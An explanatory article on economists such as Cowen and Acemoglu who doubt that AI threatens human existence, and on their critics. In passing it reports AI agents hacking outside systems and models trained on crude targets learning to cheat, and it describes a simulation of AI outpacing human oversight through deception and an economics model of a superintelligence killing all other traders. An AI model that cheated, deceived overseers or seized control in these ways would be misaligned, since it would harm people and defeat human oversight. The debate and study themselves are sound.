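# Economists Who Publicly Doubt That AI Threatens Human Existence

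## The economists, their claims and the terms of the dispute

Several well-known economists have publicly rejected or played down the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity or permanently deprive it of control over its own future. The two central figures, Tyler Cowen and Daron Acemoglu, hold different positions. Cowen thinks that AI will change the world radically and that nobody can say how. Acemoglu thinks that the industry exaggerates what its systems can do, and that the serious damage will be to jobs, equality and democracy. Other economists, not all of them skeptics, have contributed models, market tests and objections.

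### The economists

Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and director of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. He co-founded the economics blog Marginal Revolution, where he set out his main argument about AI risk, and he hosts the interview podcast Conversations with Tyler. He is enthusiastic about AI and even expects it to remake economics. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he published a monograph in March 2026 on a "pending AI revolution" and the decline of marginalism, the analysis of choices by small increments that gave his blog its name.

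Acemoglu is an institute professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for work on how institutions form and shape prosperity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same*, describes the part of Acemoglu's research most relevant to AI, a framework built with Pascual Restrepo in which automation pushes workers out of some tasks while new technology may also create new ones. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that anyone who still dismisses AI models as mere parrots has their head in the sand, but he is equally unwilling to trust that everything will work out.

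Robin Hanson, also of George Mason, took the skeptical side in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long predicted human extinction. Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* traces the phrase "AI go foom", meaning a sudden, runaway rise in machine intelligence, to that debate. Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto, co-author of *Prediction Machines*, a book on the economics of machine learning, answered Acemoglu point by point in October 2026. Noah Smith, who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, is harder to classify. In its *Roundup #88*, from September 2026, he scolded progressives for refusing to admit that private companies could build something powerful enough to endanger humanity.

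Charles Jones of Stanford University and Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia do not dismiss the danger. Jones includes the chance of extinction in models of economic growth. Halperin asks how interest rates would behave if investors expected an AI boom or an AI catastrophe.

### The claim and its vocabulary

The argument that AI threatens human existence is that AI systems may come to outperform people at nearly everything, they may not share people's aims, and people may then be unable to stop them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) summarizes this as the idea that a superintelligent machine could eventually "break containment and destroy humanity". The machine wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone. In July 2026, employees of AI laboratories published a milder version of the argument in a statement that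 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced. They warned that AI might advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems".

The argument that AI threatens human existence depends on several claims, and an opponent needs to refute only one. Acemoglu disputes the claim about AI's capability, and Gans mostly disputes the claim that people could not cope with systems that misbehave. Cowen argues instead that no one can judge how strong these claims are.

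| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | The risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects | A virus that killed everyone would qualify, and so would a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow; a deep recession would not. |
| AGI (artificial general intelligence) | AI that matches people across most cognitive work | One system does the desk work of an accountant, a lawyer and an engineer, each as well as a competent professional. |
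| Superintelligence | AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive work | One system far outdoes the best physicists, generals and investors in their own fields. |
| Alignment | Making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend | Told to make a program pass its tests, an aligned assistant repairs the program; a misaligned one deletes the tests. |
| Equilibrium | A state in which no person or firm gains by changing course, given what the others do | Every laboratory races because its rivals race, and none gains by slowing down alone. |
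| Total factor productivity (TFP) | Output per unit of labor and capital combined | A bakery that makes 5 percent more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 5 percent. |

Two of these terms change meaning from one text to the next. Acemoglu (2021), in *The AI we should fear is already here*, described AGI as the point at which machines perform "at human or superhuman levels in most activities". In an August 2024 column, published in Hungarian as Portfolio's *Acemoglu* (2024), he used AGI to mean a superintelligence able to surpass every human at most cognitive tasks. The second definition sets a much higher bar, which makes it easier to defend the claim that AGI is far off.

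Acemoglu also uses "alignment" more broadly than safety researchers usually do. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, Acemoglu (2026) counts a system as misaligned if it departs from the goals people set for it, breaks ethical precepts or breaks the law. He then asks whose objectives the word refers to, since the owners of AI companies and American workers want different things. A system that faithfully helped its owner impoverish everybody else would be aligned in the narrower sense but would lack what Acemoglu calls societal alignment.

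### Four replies

Economists' skepticism about AI catastrophe consists of at least four separate claims. A person can accept one and reject the rest, and evidence that refutes one may not weaken the others.

**Extinction is improbable.** Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Cowen's at George Mason, gives this answer without qualification. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says that he scoffs at the prospect of AI-driven extinction. He has also bet against the end of the world. He paid Greg Colburn $250, and if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030, Colburn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation. The bet is weaker evidence of Caplan's view than his scoffing, because someone who put the chance of doom by that date at 10 percent would also gladly take his side. For that person, a 90 percent chance of $500 is worth $450.

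Cowen has also given this answer. In an interview conducted before OpenAI released GPT-4, and excerpted by The Book Haven, he said he had never been convinced by the scenario in which AI destroys the world or turns people into paper clips. He argued that a language model does not think and cannot act on the physical world in the way required for that to happen. These claims are weaker now that companies deploy AI agents that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. His later argument does not depend on these claims.

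**Nobody can know the probability.** Cowen is known for this position. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he recommended "radical agnosticism" toward all detailed forecasts, arguing that no one has ever foreseen where a radical technology would lead. This is hard to reconcile with Caplan's claim, because someone who cannot know a probability cannot know that it is low. Cowen himself blurs the distinction by calling every specific scenario "pretty unlikely" in the same sentence in which he recommends agnosticism. Despite his agnosticism, he supports work on alignment and has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program.

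**The necessary technology is far off.** In the 2024 column, Acemoglu called it very unlikely that the world was on a path to AGI. Two years later he told an Oxford audience that AI was still a long way from becoming a superhuman force, according to elDiarioAR's *Daron Acemoglu, Nobel de Economía*. New results can overturn this claim faster than any of the others, and Acemoglu has already softened his position somewhat. In 2021 he wrote that AI had nothing close to true reasoning, but by August 2026 he was praising to Lichtenberg the way AI models produce mathematical proofs. Even if the technology is fifty years away, it could still cause a catastrophe, though there would be more time to prepare.

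**Talk of extinction diverts attention from real harms.** Acemoglu also makes this argument, more often than any other. At Oxford he declined to rule extinction out, but he complained that the debate hides nearer, more mundane dangers, above all the concentration of AI in a handful of companies. In an article that MIT News summarizes, he called AI "one of the gravest threats that humanity has ever faced", but added that rule by superintelligent machines was not the main reason.

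This last claim is about how people spend their attention, so it could be true even if the danger of extinction were large, and it provides no evidence that the danger is small. Scott Alexander argued in 2021, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, that the problems AI causes today do not show that it will cause no worse ones later.

Gans (2026) fits none of the four. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, he grants that the risks are there "for sure" but objects to the remedy. He would let people experiment with AI and deal with its failures as they come, just as societies already live with human failings.

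### How much change Cowen and Acemoglu expect

Cowen expects radical change. In a 2023 post, he told American readers that they had spent their lives in a bubble without truly transformative technology, and that AI was about to burst it. Acemoglu expects no such break in the coming decade. In a July 2026 interview with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), Acemoglu conceded that AI models had improved faster than he had foreseen. He said he would therefore raise his estimates of AI's economic effect, "but not radically", because the applications ordinary firms need had developed slowly.

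Cowen and Acemoglu disagree less about growth than this suggests. In the same interview, Cowen dismissed "crazy utopian or dystopian estimates" and said it was reasonable to expect half a percentage point of extra productivity growth, roughly what the computer boom of the late 1990s delivered. Acemoglu replied that half a point would be amazing and that he wished it were so. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) outlines a talk in which Cowen projects that growth will rise from about 2 to about 2.5 percent, with human bottlenecks (slow steps that still depend on people) preventing a larger increase.

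Cowen and Acemoglu nearly reverse positions on employment. In his talk, Cowen predicted upheaval in jobs and status without mass unemployment. The radical change he expects is in how people live and who holds status, and it need not bring spectacular growth. Acemoglu told the American broadcaster CBS in October 2026 that unemployment could triple within ten years if nobody acts, according to Watson's *Was der «einflussreichste Ökonom der Welt» über KI denkt, gefällt nicht allen*.

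### From 2021 to autumn 2026

In his *Washington Post* article of July 21, 2021, Acemoglu wrote that AI had progressed almost entirely on narrow tasks, and that people should fear "what it is now" rather than what it might become. He wanted public oversight of how AI is used. According to MIT News, he already saw its effects in the labor market, criminal justice and democratic debate.

Cowen's post followed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. An open letter that month called for a pause in AI development, and more than 30,000 people signed it. Cowen took the opposite view and urged his readers to "take the plunge".

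In May 2024 Acemoglu published *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. According to 梁 (2026), *谁想体验一把集体失业？*, a Chinese survey of the growth debate, the paper estimated AI's total contribution to TFP over ten years at no more than 0.66 percent. The paper deals with output, not extinction, but Acemoglu's two doubts support each other. He told Fortune (2026) that truly huge productivity gains would require "something close to AGI", so anyone who thinks AGI is remote has a reason to expect modest gains.

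Public talk of extinction then declined, and in March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy asked why it had stopped. It resumed within months. In August, with AI companies still growing fast, Cowen wrote in *The Free Press* that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the technology. The same month, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he challenged people who foresee disaster to buy puts, options that pay off when share prices fall. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied on September 10 that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. In October, Shapira discussed the challenge with the writer Robert Wright in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift*.

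By then the dispute was no longer only academic. Agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into outside systems. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at around 10 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged the need to slow down but said that competition kept him from doing so alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk also backed a slower pace. Smith's September roundup cited polling in which majorities of both American parties worried about existential risk from AI.

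Acemoglu welcomed the admission that the race had been irresponsible but rejected the diagnosis behind it. In his September article, he blamed the break-ins on "distorted intelligence," arguing that companies had trained their models to chase crude numerical targets and the models had learned to cheat. He saw no compelling evidence that better trained and better monitored systems would escape human control. Gans replied on October 10 that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted, and that this combination is the traditional fear in the AI safety literature.

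## Cowen's argument from radical uncertainty

In his March 2023 post, Cowen does not examine how an AI system might kill everyone, or what might stop it. Put in order, the argument he made in Marginal Revolution runs as follows:

1. Nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea of what would follow. People are bad at predicting the medium-term and long-term results of radical technologies, and AI is such a technology.
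2. Every specific long-run scenario is therefore unlikely, and extinction is one of them.
3. Destruction is easier to imagine than a working order, so people who argue about the far future for long enough grow pessimistic whatever the truth is.
4. The calm that Americans have known for decades, with military dominance abroad and no radical technological change, is ending anyway.
5. If Americans wait, China may build the technology first, and no international agreement is available to prevent that.
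6. AI offers immense benefits, including help against other existential risks.

Cowen concludes that Americans should proceed. Premises 1 to 3 are about what to believe, and premises 4 to 6 are about what to do. He is pessimistic about forecasting except in the short term, which he says people can predict, "albeit imperfectly".

### Hayek, Popper and Knight

Cowen tells worried readers that at some point their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to pull them away from thoughts of doom. Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in a 1945 essay that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered in fragments among millions of people, and that no planner could collect it. People coordinate through prices instead. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers who have never heard of the mine use less tin. This produces an order that nobody designed or could have described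 in advance.

This gives Cowen a respectable reason to distrust long chains of argument about doom. Someone in 1900 could not have explained how New York would feed itself in 2000, but the city still did. Similarly, if people today cannot see how a society full of powerful AI would function, that is weak evidence that it will collapse. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, made a related argument that nobody can predict future discoveries, or the parts of history that depend on them.

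Hayek, however, was describing an order among humans. Markets serve human wants because humans do the buying and selling, and no trader is capable enough to overpower all the others and take what he wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, made this objection in a reply to Cowen. He shares Cowen's enthusiasm for growth and for nearly every past technology. But he thinks the world suits people because human intelligence has shaped it without a competing intelligence, and he expects different results once that changes.

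Cowen's term "radical uncertainty" belongs to another tradition, which economists usually trace to Frank Knight, though Cowen does not mention him. In a 1921 book, Knight separated risk from uncertainty. A champagne maker faces risk because he knows from experience roughly what share of his bottles will burst, and he can treat the loss as a cost. An entrepreneur who launches a product unlike any before it faces uncertainty because there are no similar launches from which to calculate the odds. She has to rely on judgment, and Knight thought profit was the reward for bearing this uncertainty.

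AI resembles the new product more than the champagne. But Knightian uncertainty doesn't favor any particular outcome. By calling every specific scenario unlikely, Cowen goes from assigning no probability to assigning a vague one.

### The "safe uncertainty fallacy"

Scott Alexander criticized this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described the fallacy as concluding that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He wrote that people had long reasoned this way about the arrival of advanced AI, though not knowing when it would arrive meant it could be soon, and that AI had then progressed faster than most of them expected.

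Alexander then looked for a better argument in Cowen's post. He tried three and rejected them all.

One argument relied on base rates. Almost nothing has ever threatened to kill all of humanity, so people need strong evidence to believe that something will, and they lack it under deep uncertainty. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what it would do, but no one would conclude that it was harmless. There is no base rate for alien starships, and he thinks there is none for machines smarter than people.

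A determined skeptic could still propose a base rate by choosing a reference class, the set of past cases from which the rate is taken. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since farming began, and none of them killed everyone, which suggests a rate near zero. Alexander counters that a more intelligent human-like species has succeeded an earlier one about a dozen times, and that the earlier one was wiped out each time, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis", a term he takes from other writers.

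AI fits neither class well. Past inventions had no goals and could not act without people, and no earlier species built its successor in a laboratory and tested it before release. Choosing between the classes requires deciding whether it matters more that people design AI or that AI may come to outthink them. That decision depends on the detailed argument about AI systems that Cowen hoped to avoid.

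In 2026, the AI expert Jerry Kaplan also used aliens as a comparison, but to argue for skepticism. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that extinction by AI is like the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow, which nobody spends time worrying about. Kaplan does not commit the fallacy Alexander described, since he says outright that the probability appears low. But his aliens are hypothetical, whereas Alexander's have already been sighted. Which comparison is better depends on whether today's AI systems are evidence of danger in the way a sighted alien ship would be, and Kaplan thinks they aren't. He traces the fear mainly to science fiction.

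Alexander next considered the argument that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is 1 percent. He answered that anyone could list a hundred possible plans for the starship's crew, from studying humans to refueling with uranium, and could lower the estimated danger further by inventing more. The calculation works only if all the items on the list are equally likely.

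Finally, Cowen might mean that people should treat the chance as zero until someone proves otherwise. Alexander recalled that early in the Covid pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could pass between humans. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus turned out to be able to spread that way.

Alexander estimated the chance of human extinction from AI at 33 percent and challenged Cowen to give a figure. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander cites as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. Alexander suspected that Cowen liked the phrase because it let him avoid choosing. He also stressed that his estimate gave humanity a two-in-three chance of surviving, and that survival would not show Cowen's argument was sound.

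The criticism of the phrase is fair, but the accusation of a fallacy is only partly fair, because Cowen never writes that AI will be fine since nobody can predict it. He recommends going ahead with AI because he thinks the earlier period of calm is ending anyway and expects China to build AI if America does not. Alexander quotes the recommendation without answering either reason.

### Counting scenarios

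When Cowen says that every possibility is distant, and that extinction can be "put on a par" with the rest, he invites readers to spread their belief evenly over the possibilities. Philosophers call the rule of equal weights the principle of indifference. They have known for more than a century that its results depend on how a person divides up the possibilities:

| Division of the future | Outcomes | Fatal outcomes | Chance of extinction |
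|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone, or it does not | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| People keep control; they lose it and survive; they lose it and die | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| One hundred scenarios, one of them fatal | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| The same hundred, with the fatal one split into 20 methods of killing | 119 | 20 | 17% |

The facts about AI are the same in every row. The 1 percent figure comes from describing survival in great detail and extinction in no detail, and someone who did the opposite would get a figure near 100 percent.

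This is also a problem for Alexander, who ends by claiming that total uncertainty about a statement should mean a probability of 50 percent. His example is a nonsense question, "are bloxors greeblic?" The rule gives inconsistent probabilities when applied to three or more mutually exclusive statements. For example, advanced AI might lead to everyone dying, everyone surviving under permanent domination, or everyone surviving in freedom. Someone who knows nothing about these outcomes and gives each 50 percent has assigned them a total probability of 150 percent, when the total cannot exceed 100 percent.

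Alexander could answer that a person who knows that the three outcomes exclude one another is no longer totally ignorant. The rule would then still hold for bloxors, but it would be useless for AI, because everyone knows something about AI. He doesn't use the rule to reach his own estimate, which he says comes from long thought about the question. His demand that Cowen present a specific case doesn't depend on the rule either. The same demand applies to Alexander, since his reply to Cowen doesn't show how he derived the 33 percent.

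Even if every specific scenario is unlikely, extinction may not be. Suppose AI could end humanity in 400 different ways, no two of which can both happen, and each has a one in 2,000 chance. A skeptic could rightly call every one of them far-fetched, yet the total chance of extinction would be 20 percent.

In his main objection, Mowshowitz asked what Cowen counts as a specific scenario. He argued that someone watching the first humans master fire could not have predicted cities or steam engines, but could reasonably have predicted that humans would dominate the Earth and destroy much of what other animals depend on. His prediction about AI is similarly broad. He expects people to build systems that are smarter and faster than they are and easy to copy. He also expects someone to give those systems ambitious goals, and argues that taking control of the future is a good way to achieve almost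 any such goal. Most versions of this would end badly, in his view, so his argument doesn't depend on which one comes true.

Cowen's inference from premise 1 to premise 2 has a real weakness, because a broad prediction is easier to get right than a detailed one. But a broad prediction still needs support at each step. Mowshowitz has to show that AI systems would be able to seize control and that human precautions would fail, and evidence about actual systems bears on both. At one point, instead of using such evidence, he writes that under true agnosticism people should consider most possible arrangements of matter, or most possible minds, and notice that few of them contain anything humans value. This applies the principle of indifference again, though developers do not pick minds at random. They train AI systems on human writing and keep the ones that customers find useful, which may or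 may not be enough to make the systems safe.

### Whether invented probabilities should guide policy

Cowen could make a stronger case by dropping the claim that extinction is unlikely and arguing only that the percentages people quote are made up, and that governments should not restrict a valuable technology because of them.

There is much to support this view. Extinction can happen only once, so nobody can check forecasts of it against past extinctions, as one can check weather forecasts against past weather. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* mocked current and former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who sort themselves by whether they put the risk above or below 10 percent, and argued that they have no framework for such figures. It compared their thinking to that of venture capitalists, who back ten wild plans because one might succeed.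 The comparison is also a reason not to take bold risks with AI, because humanity couldn't recover from extinction the way an investor can recover from nine failed bets.

*0. Introduction* gives a more sympathetic reading of Cowen. It opens a series written for effective altruists, a community that tries to work out how to do the most good, and treats his agnosticism as a serious disagreement about method, specifically about how much anyone can learn about future AI from armchair reasoning. It compares him to Anthropic, whose researchers have written that even the near-term behavior of AI systems is very hard to predict, and that predicting the safety of future systems seems harder still.

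Anthropic, however, concluded from this that it should pursue several lines of safety research at once. The mathematician Timothy Gowers drew a similar conclusion in October 2026. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), he writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety precisely because he did not know how worried to be. He adds that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, the expected gain would be more than eight million lives. A follower of Cowen could object that the 0.1 percent is invented too, but funding a few mathematicians costs so little that the work would be worth paying for even if the true figure were far lower.

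The importance of the missing probability therefore depends on how much a precaution would give up. Suppose, for illustration, that a future with rapid AI development is worth 100 if humanity survives and nothing if it does not. Slower development would halve the chance of extinction but reduce the value of survival to 95. Slowing down is then the better choice only if the chance of extinction under rapid development exceeds about 9.5 percent. If the delay reduces the value of survival by 1 point instead of 5, the threshold falls to about 2 percent. People who cannot agree whether the chance is 3 percent or 30 percent could still agree to the 1-point delay, but they would have no agreed basis for deciding on the 5-point delay. Cowen's objection is strong against restrictions that give up a lot and weak against precautions that give up little, such as the alignment research he has funded.

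Economists have also studied how to choose when no single probability is justified. Under one well-known rule, the decision-maker considers every probability she can't exclude and picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. If the chance of extinction in the example could be anywhere from 1 to 33 percent, rapid development is worth 67 at worst. Slower development is worth about 79 at worst, even with the larger loss from delay, so a cautious person would slow down. Cowen could reply that slowing down might increase the danger by putting a less careful rival in the lead. That may be true, but it would need separate evidence about rivals.

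In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, the philosopher Richard Chappell complains about colleagues who confidently dismiss AI risk. He often cannot tell whether they think the danger is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it is not. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Cowen's own optimism

Cowen is less agnostic about the benefits, writing in the same post that the good from the coming technological change "will considerably outweigh the bad". But according to premise 1, nobody is good at predicting the overall result of a radical technology.

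Cowen's evidence is the printing press. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and Cowen links it to Europe's wars of religion. He would still take the press "in a heartbeat". Most people would agree, but they can judge the press because they know how it turned out. The example also has a selection problem, because any species that looks back over its inventions will have survived them all, however dangerous they were.

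Cowen could defend his optimism by saying that major inventions have usually been good for people, so AI probably will be too. This argument is reasonable and would also give him a low probability of extinction. But it relies on a reference class, past inventions, so in making it he would no longer be a radical agnostic. He would have to explain why AI belongs with the printing press and not with the rise of a more intelligent species.

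Applied evenly, agnosticism would weaken extreme views on both sides. Cowen's examples give equally good reason to doubt someone who is 95 percent sure of extinction and someone who is 95 percent sure that all will be well, because both claim to know a great deal about a technology that does not yet exist.

### Slower and safer development

Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that people will face radical uncertainty anyway, so "ongoing stasis" is not an option and the question is whether they get something in return.

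Mowshowitz accepted that the calm was over, and said that if everyone had to fly eventually, he would work on airplane safety or build a different plane. This reply seems right. Even if the world is bound to change, that doesn't mean it must change as fast as possible, or that all ways of building AI are equally dangerous. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop developing more powerful models while people kept using the existing ones and finding new uses for them. The world would still change during such a pause.

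Cowen has since conceded part of this. In his 2026 article on what could stop AI, he wrote that the exact speed of AI progress would vary with economic and political circumstances. He also argued that a financial crash would not end that progress, just as Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst. That is a good reason to expect powerful AI eventually, but it does not show that governments cannot influence when it arrives or how carefully companies test it.

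The argument against slowing down therefore depends mainly on rivalry between countries, a premise Cowen still holds. In March, Cowen (2026) warned in *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* that America's enemies would not slow down, however tempting it was for the American government to do so.

Events in 2026 gave him some support. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after its model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. She argues that no company wants to slow down first because every week of delay gives competitors a chance to win customers, investors and researchers. When the heads of the leading laboratories backed a slower pace in September, President Trump refused. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's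 leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

The same events also show that restraint is possible, since OpenAI stopped for several weeks at considerable expense. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. The conference did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from getting ahead of what scientists understood about safety. The article warns that scientific rivals restrain themselves more easily than commercial ones, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

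How much a slowdown would hurt America also depends on the size of its lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance. Cowen also considers the Western position very strong. He told Sullivan and Finer (2026), in *AI With a Western Soul*, that the smartest AI systems are "very western" and that this is arguably the biggest soft-power victory in history. A country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for safety, so Cowen would need to argue that the lead is fragile or that a short delay would lose most of it.

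### The long-run future in *Stubborn Attachments*

Cowen's agnosticism about AI fits poorly with his philosophy of the long run. In *Stubborn Attachments*, his 2018 book on the moral importance of economic growth, he argues that people should care about the distant future nearly as much as the present, and that societies should aim to grow as fast as they sustainably can while respecting human rights. He values growth so highly because it compounds. An economy that grows by 2.5 percent a year will be about 63 percent larger after a century than one that grows by 2 percent.

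The same reasoning makes survival extremely valuable, since extinction would end all growth for good. Cowen counts the stability of civilization among his central concerns in the book. By that standard, even a 1 percent chance of extinction would be very serious, and calling it a distant possibility would not justify dismissing it.

He also argues in the book that ignorance of distant consequences should not stop people from acting, because some benefits and harms are large enough to stand out from the general uncertainty. Preventing human extinction seems an obvious candidate. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on the world's most pressing problems, questioned Cowen about the book at length in Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (2018).

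Cowen can reply that stagnation is dangerous too. He suggests in the 2023 post that a society too timid to welcome more intelligence might perish with or without AI. His hope that AI will help with other existential risks fits the book well. In a more recent talk described by New Savanna, he called AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis. But to settle the matter, he would have to compare the dangers of going without AI with those of building it. That comparison requires at least rough probabilities, and he has said nobody can supply them.

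### What Cowen said before and after the post

Cowen's remark that language models do not think comes from an interview held before the post. Jon Baskin interviewed him in January 2023 for the magazine *The Point*, and Cowen announced the interview's publication that February in Marginal Revolution's *My Progress Studies conversation with Jon Baskin of The Point* (2023). He told Baskin that AI would write about half of all computer code within roughly two years, and that people would have AI tutors in nearly every subject within one year. He later exempted short-term predictions like these from his doubts.

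Between January and March, Cowen shifted his argument from facts about AI systems, which new systems could overturn, to the limits of human foresight. The later argument is more durable but less informative, because he would have had just as much reason to make it if the danger were great.

When OpenAI released its o3 model on April 16, 2025, Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025) that he considered it AGI, "seriously". Many researchers still thought AGI was years away. Cowen gave no formal test and advised readers to ask o3 many questions, then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. In a follow-up quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he said he did not mind if others rejected the label, but insisted that o3 beat humans on a vast range of topics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s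 Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen rarely mentioned prominent skeptics.

Two years earlier, in the *Free Press* reprint of his post, Cowen (2023) had described AGI as AI so good that it is indistinguishable from human intelligence. If o3 met that standard, AGI had arrived without a disaster. This is weak evidence about extinction risk, because the people who worry about extinction mostly fear superintelligence, which is a much greater threat than a model that answers questions well.

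Cowen drew a different lesson from o3. He wrote that AGI is "not much of a social event per se", since people will need a long time to learn to use it properly. He still expected AI to change people's lives. In May 2025 he and Avital Balwit of Anthropic predicted, in the title of an essay in *The Free Press*, that AI would change what it is to be human. A year later, according to Fortune (2026), he told an audience in New York that AI "will change most jobs". The magazine also reported that he was concerned about the psychological, social and institutional difficulties of adjusting.

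These statements are compatible with one another but harder to reconcile with the post, because most of them are forecasts about the medium-term effects of a radical technology. Cowen went further in August 2026, while challenging worried people to bet on falling share prices. He suggested in Marginal Revolution that they hesitated because they sensed, deep down, that "it really won't be that bad after all", and added, "Words to live by."

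## Cowen's demand for a mathematical model, and the models that exist

Two months after his post on radical agnosticism, Cowen gave another reason to discount the warnings, which was that the people issuing them had no mathematical model. In a May 15, 2023 interview with the economist Russ Roberts, EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said he had asked many well-informed people for a model of how the world was supposed to end. According to *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk*, a forum post that quotes the passage, he concluded that some twenty years of serious discussion had not produced "a single model".

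Cowen compared this with Covid and climate change, where he said people can look at many models, decide whether they like them, and see how they perform against data. He wanted to invite believers in AI catastrophe to "join the discourse of science", not to dismiss their idea. According to the episode description, which he shared in his blog post *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he also found the worriers too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. His demand for a model was therefore also an argument about who has to prove what before governments act.

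The forecasting site Manifold soon had a market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge, by October 15, 2023, that someone had developed a mathematical model of AI existential risk. One reader sent him a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI systems become better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing them. The reader said Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence.

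### What economists want from a model

An epidemic model is a good example of what Cowen had in mind. Suppose each infected person infects three others within five days. One case then leads to 243 new cases in the fifth round of infection, 25 days later. Doctors can test the assumption by counting those cases, since a count of about 240 would support it and a count of 40 would show it was wrong. Anyone who disagrees with the number three can replace it and see how the predicted number of cases changes.

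Economists usually also want the people in a model to make choices. When infections rise, many people stay home before any government tells them to, and an epidemic model that ignores this will predict too many deaths. A model of AI risk in the same style would give laboratories, regulators and AI systems their own aims and options, and their actions would lead to disaster or safety.

Taken literally, Cowen's claim was false when he made it. Leopold Aschenbrenner had published a growth model in 2020 in which the yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. That model covered technology in general, but other researchers had modeled AI systems that pursue an incomplete version of what people want. Cowen's claim was closer to the truth if he meant a model that derives an AI takeover from incentives and is then tested against data.

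### A market in which one trader can kill the others

A direct reply appeared a year later on *LessWrong*, a forum where many people worried about AI gather. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* starts from a textbook model of trade. Each person owns some quantity of every good, everyone trades at the same prices, and each buys the bundle they like best among those they can afford. Prices settle where demand for every good equals supply.

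The post then makes one of the traders a superintelligence that can kill all the others before the market opens and take their goods. For example, if it owns 10 of the world's 100 units of electricity and 1 of the 50 units of land, it can get only what those holdings will buy through trade, but it gets all the electricity and land by killing everyone. Since it always wants more of every good, killing is never the worse choice. The post's theorem is that an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody always exists, and that no other equilibrium leaves the AI better off.

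The post admits that this feels "almost like cheating". Traders in ordinary economic models don't murder each other because murder isn't an option in those models. The theorem would also hold for a human trader who had the same power and cared only about his own goods. It therefore depends on two assumptions, that an AI could kill everyone without any loss to itself and that its goals would leave out human lives. The post replies that a skeptic who rejects the first assumption should support safeguards to keep AI systems unable to kill, and that one who rejects the second is taking up a question that the field of alignment studies.

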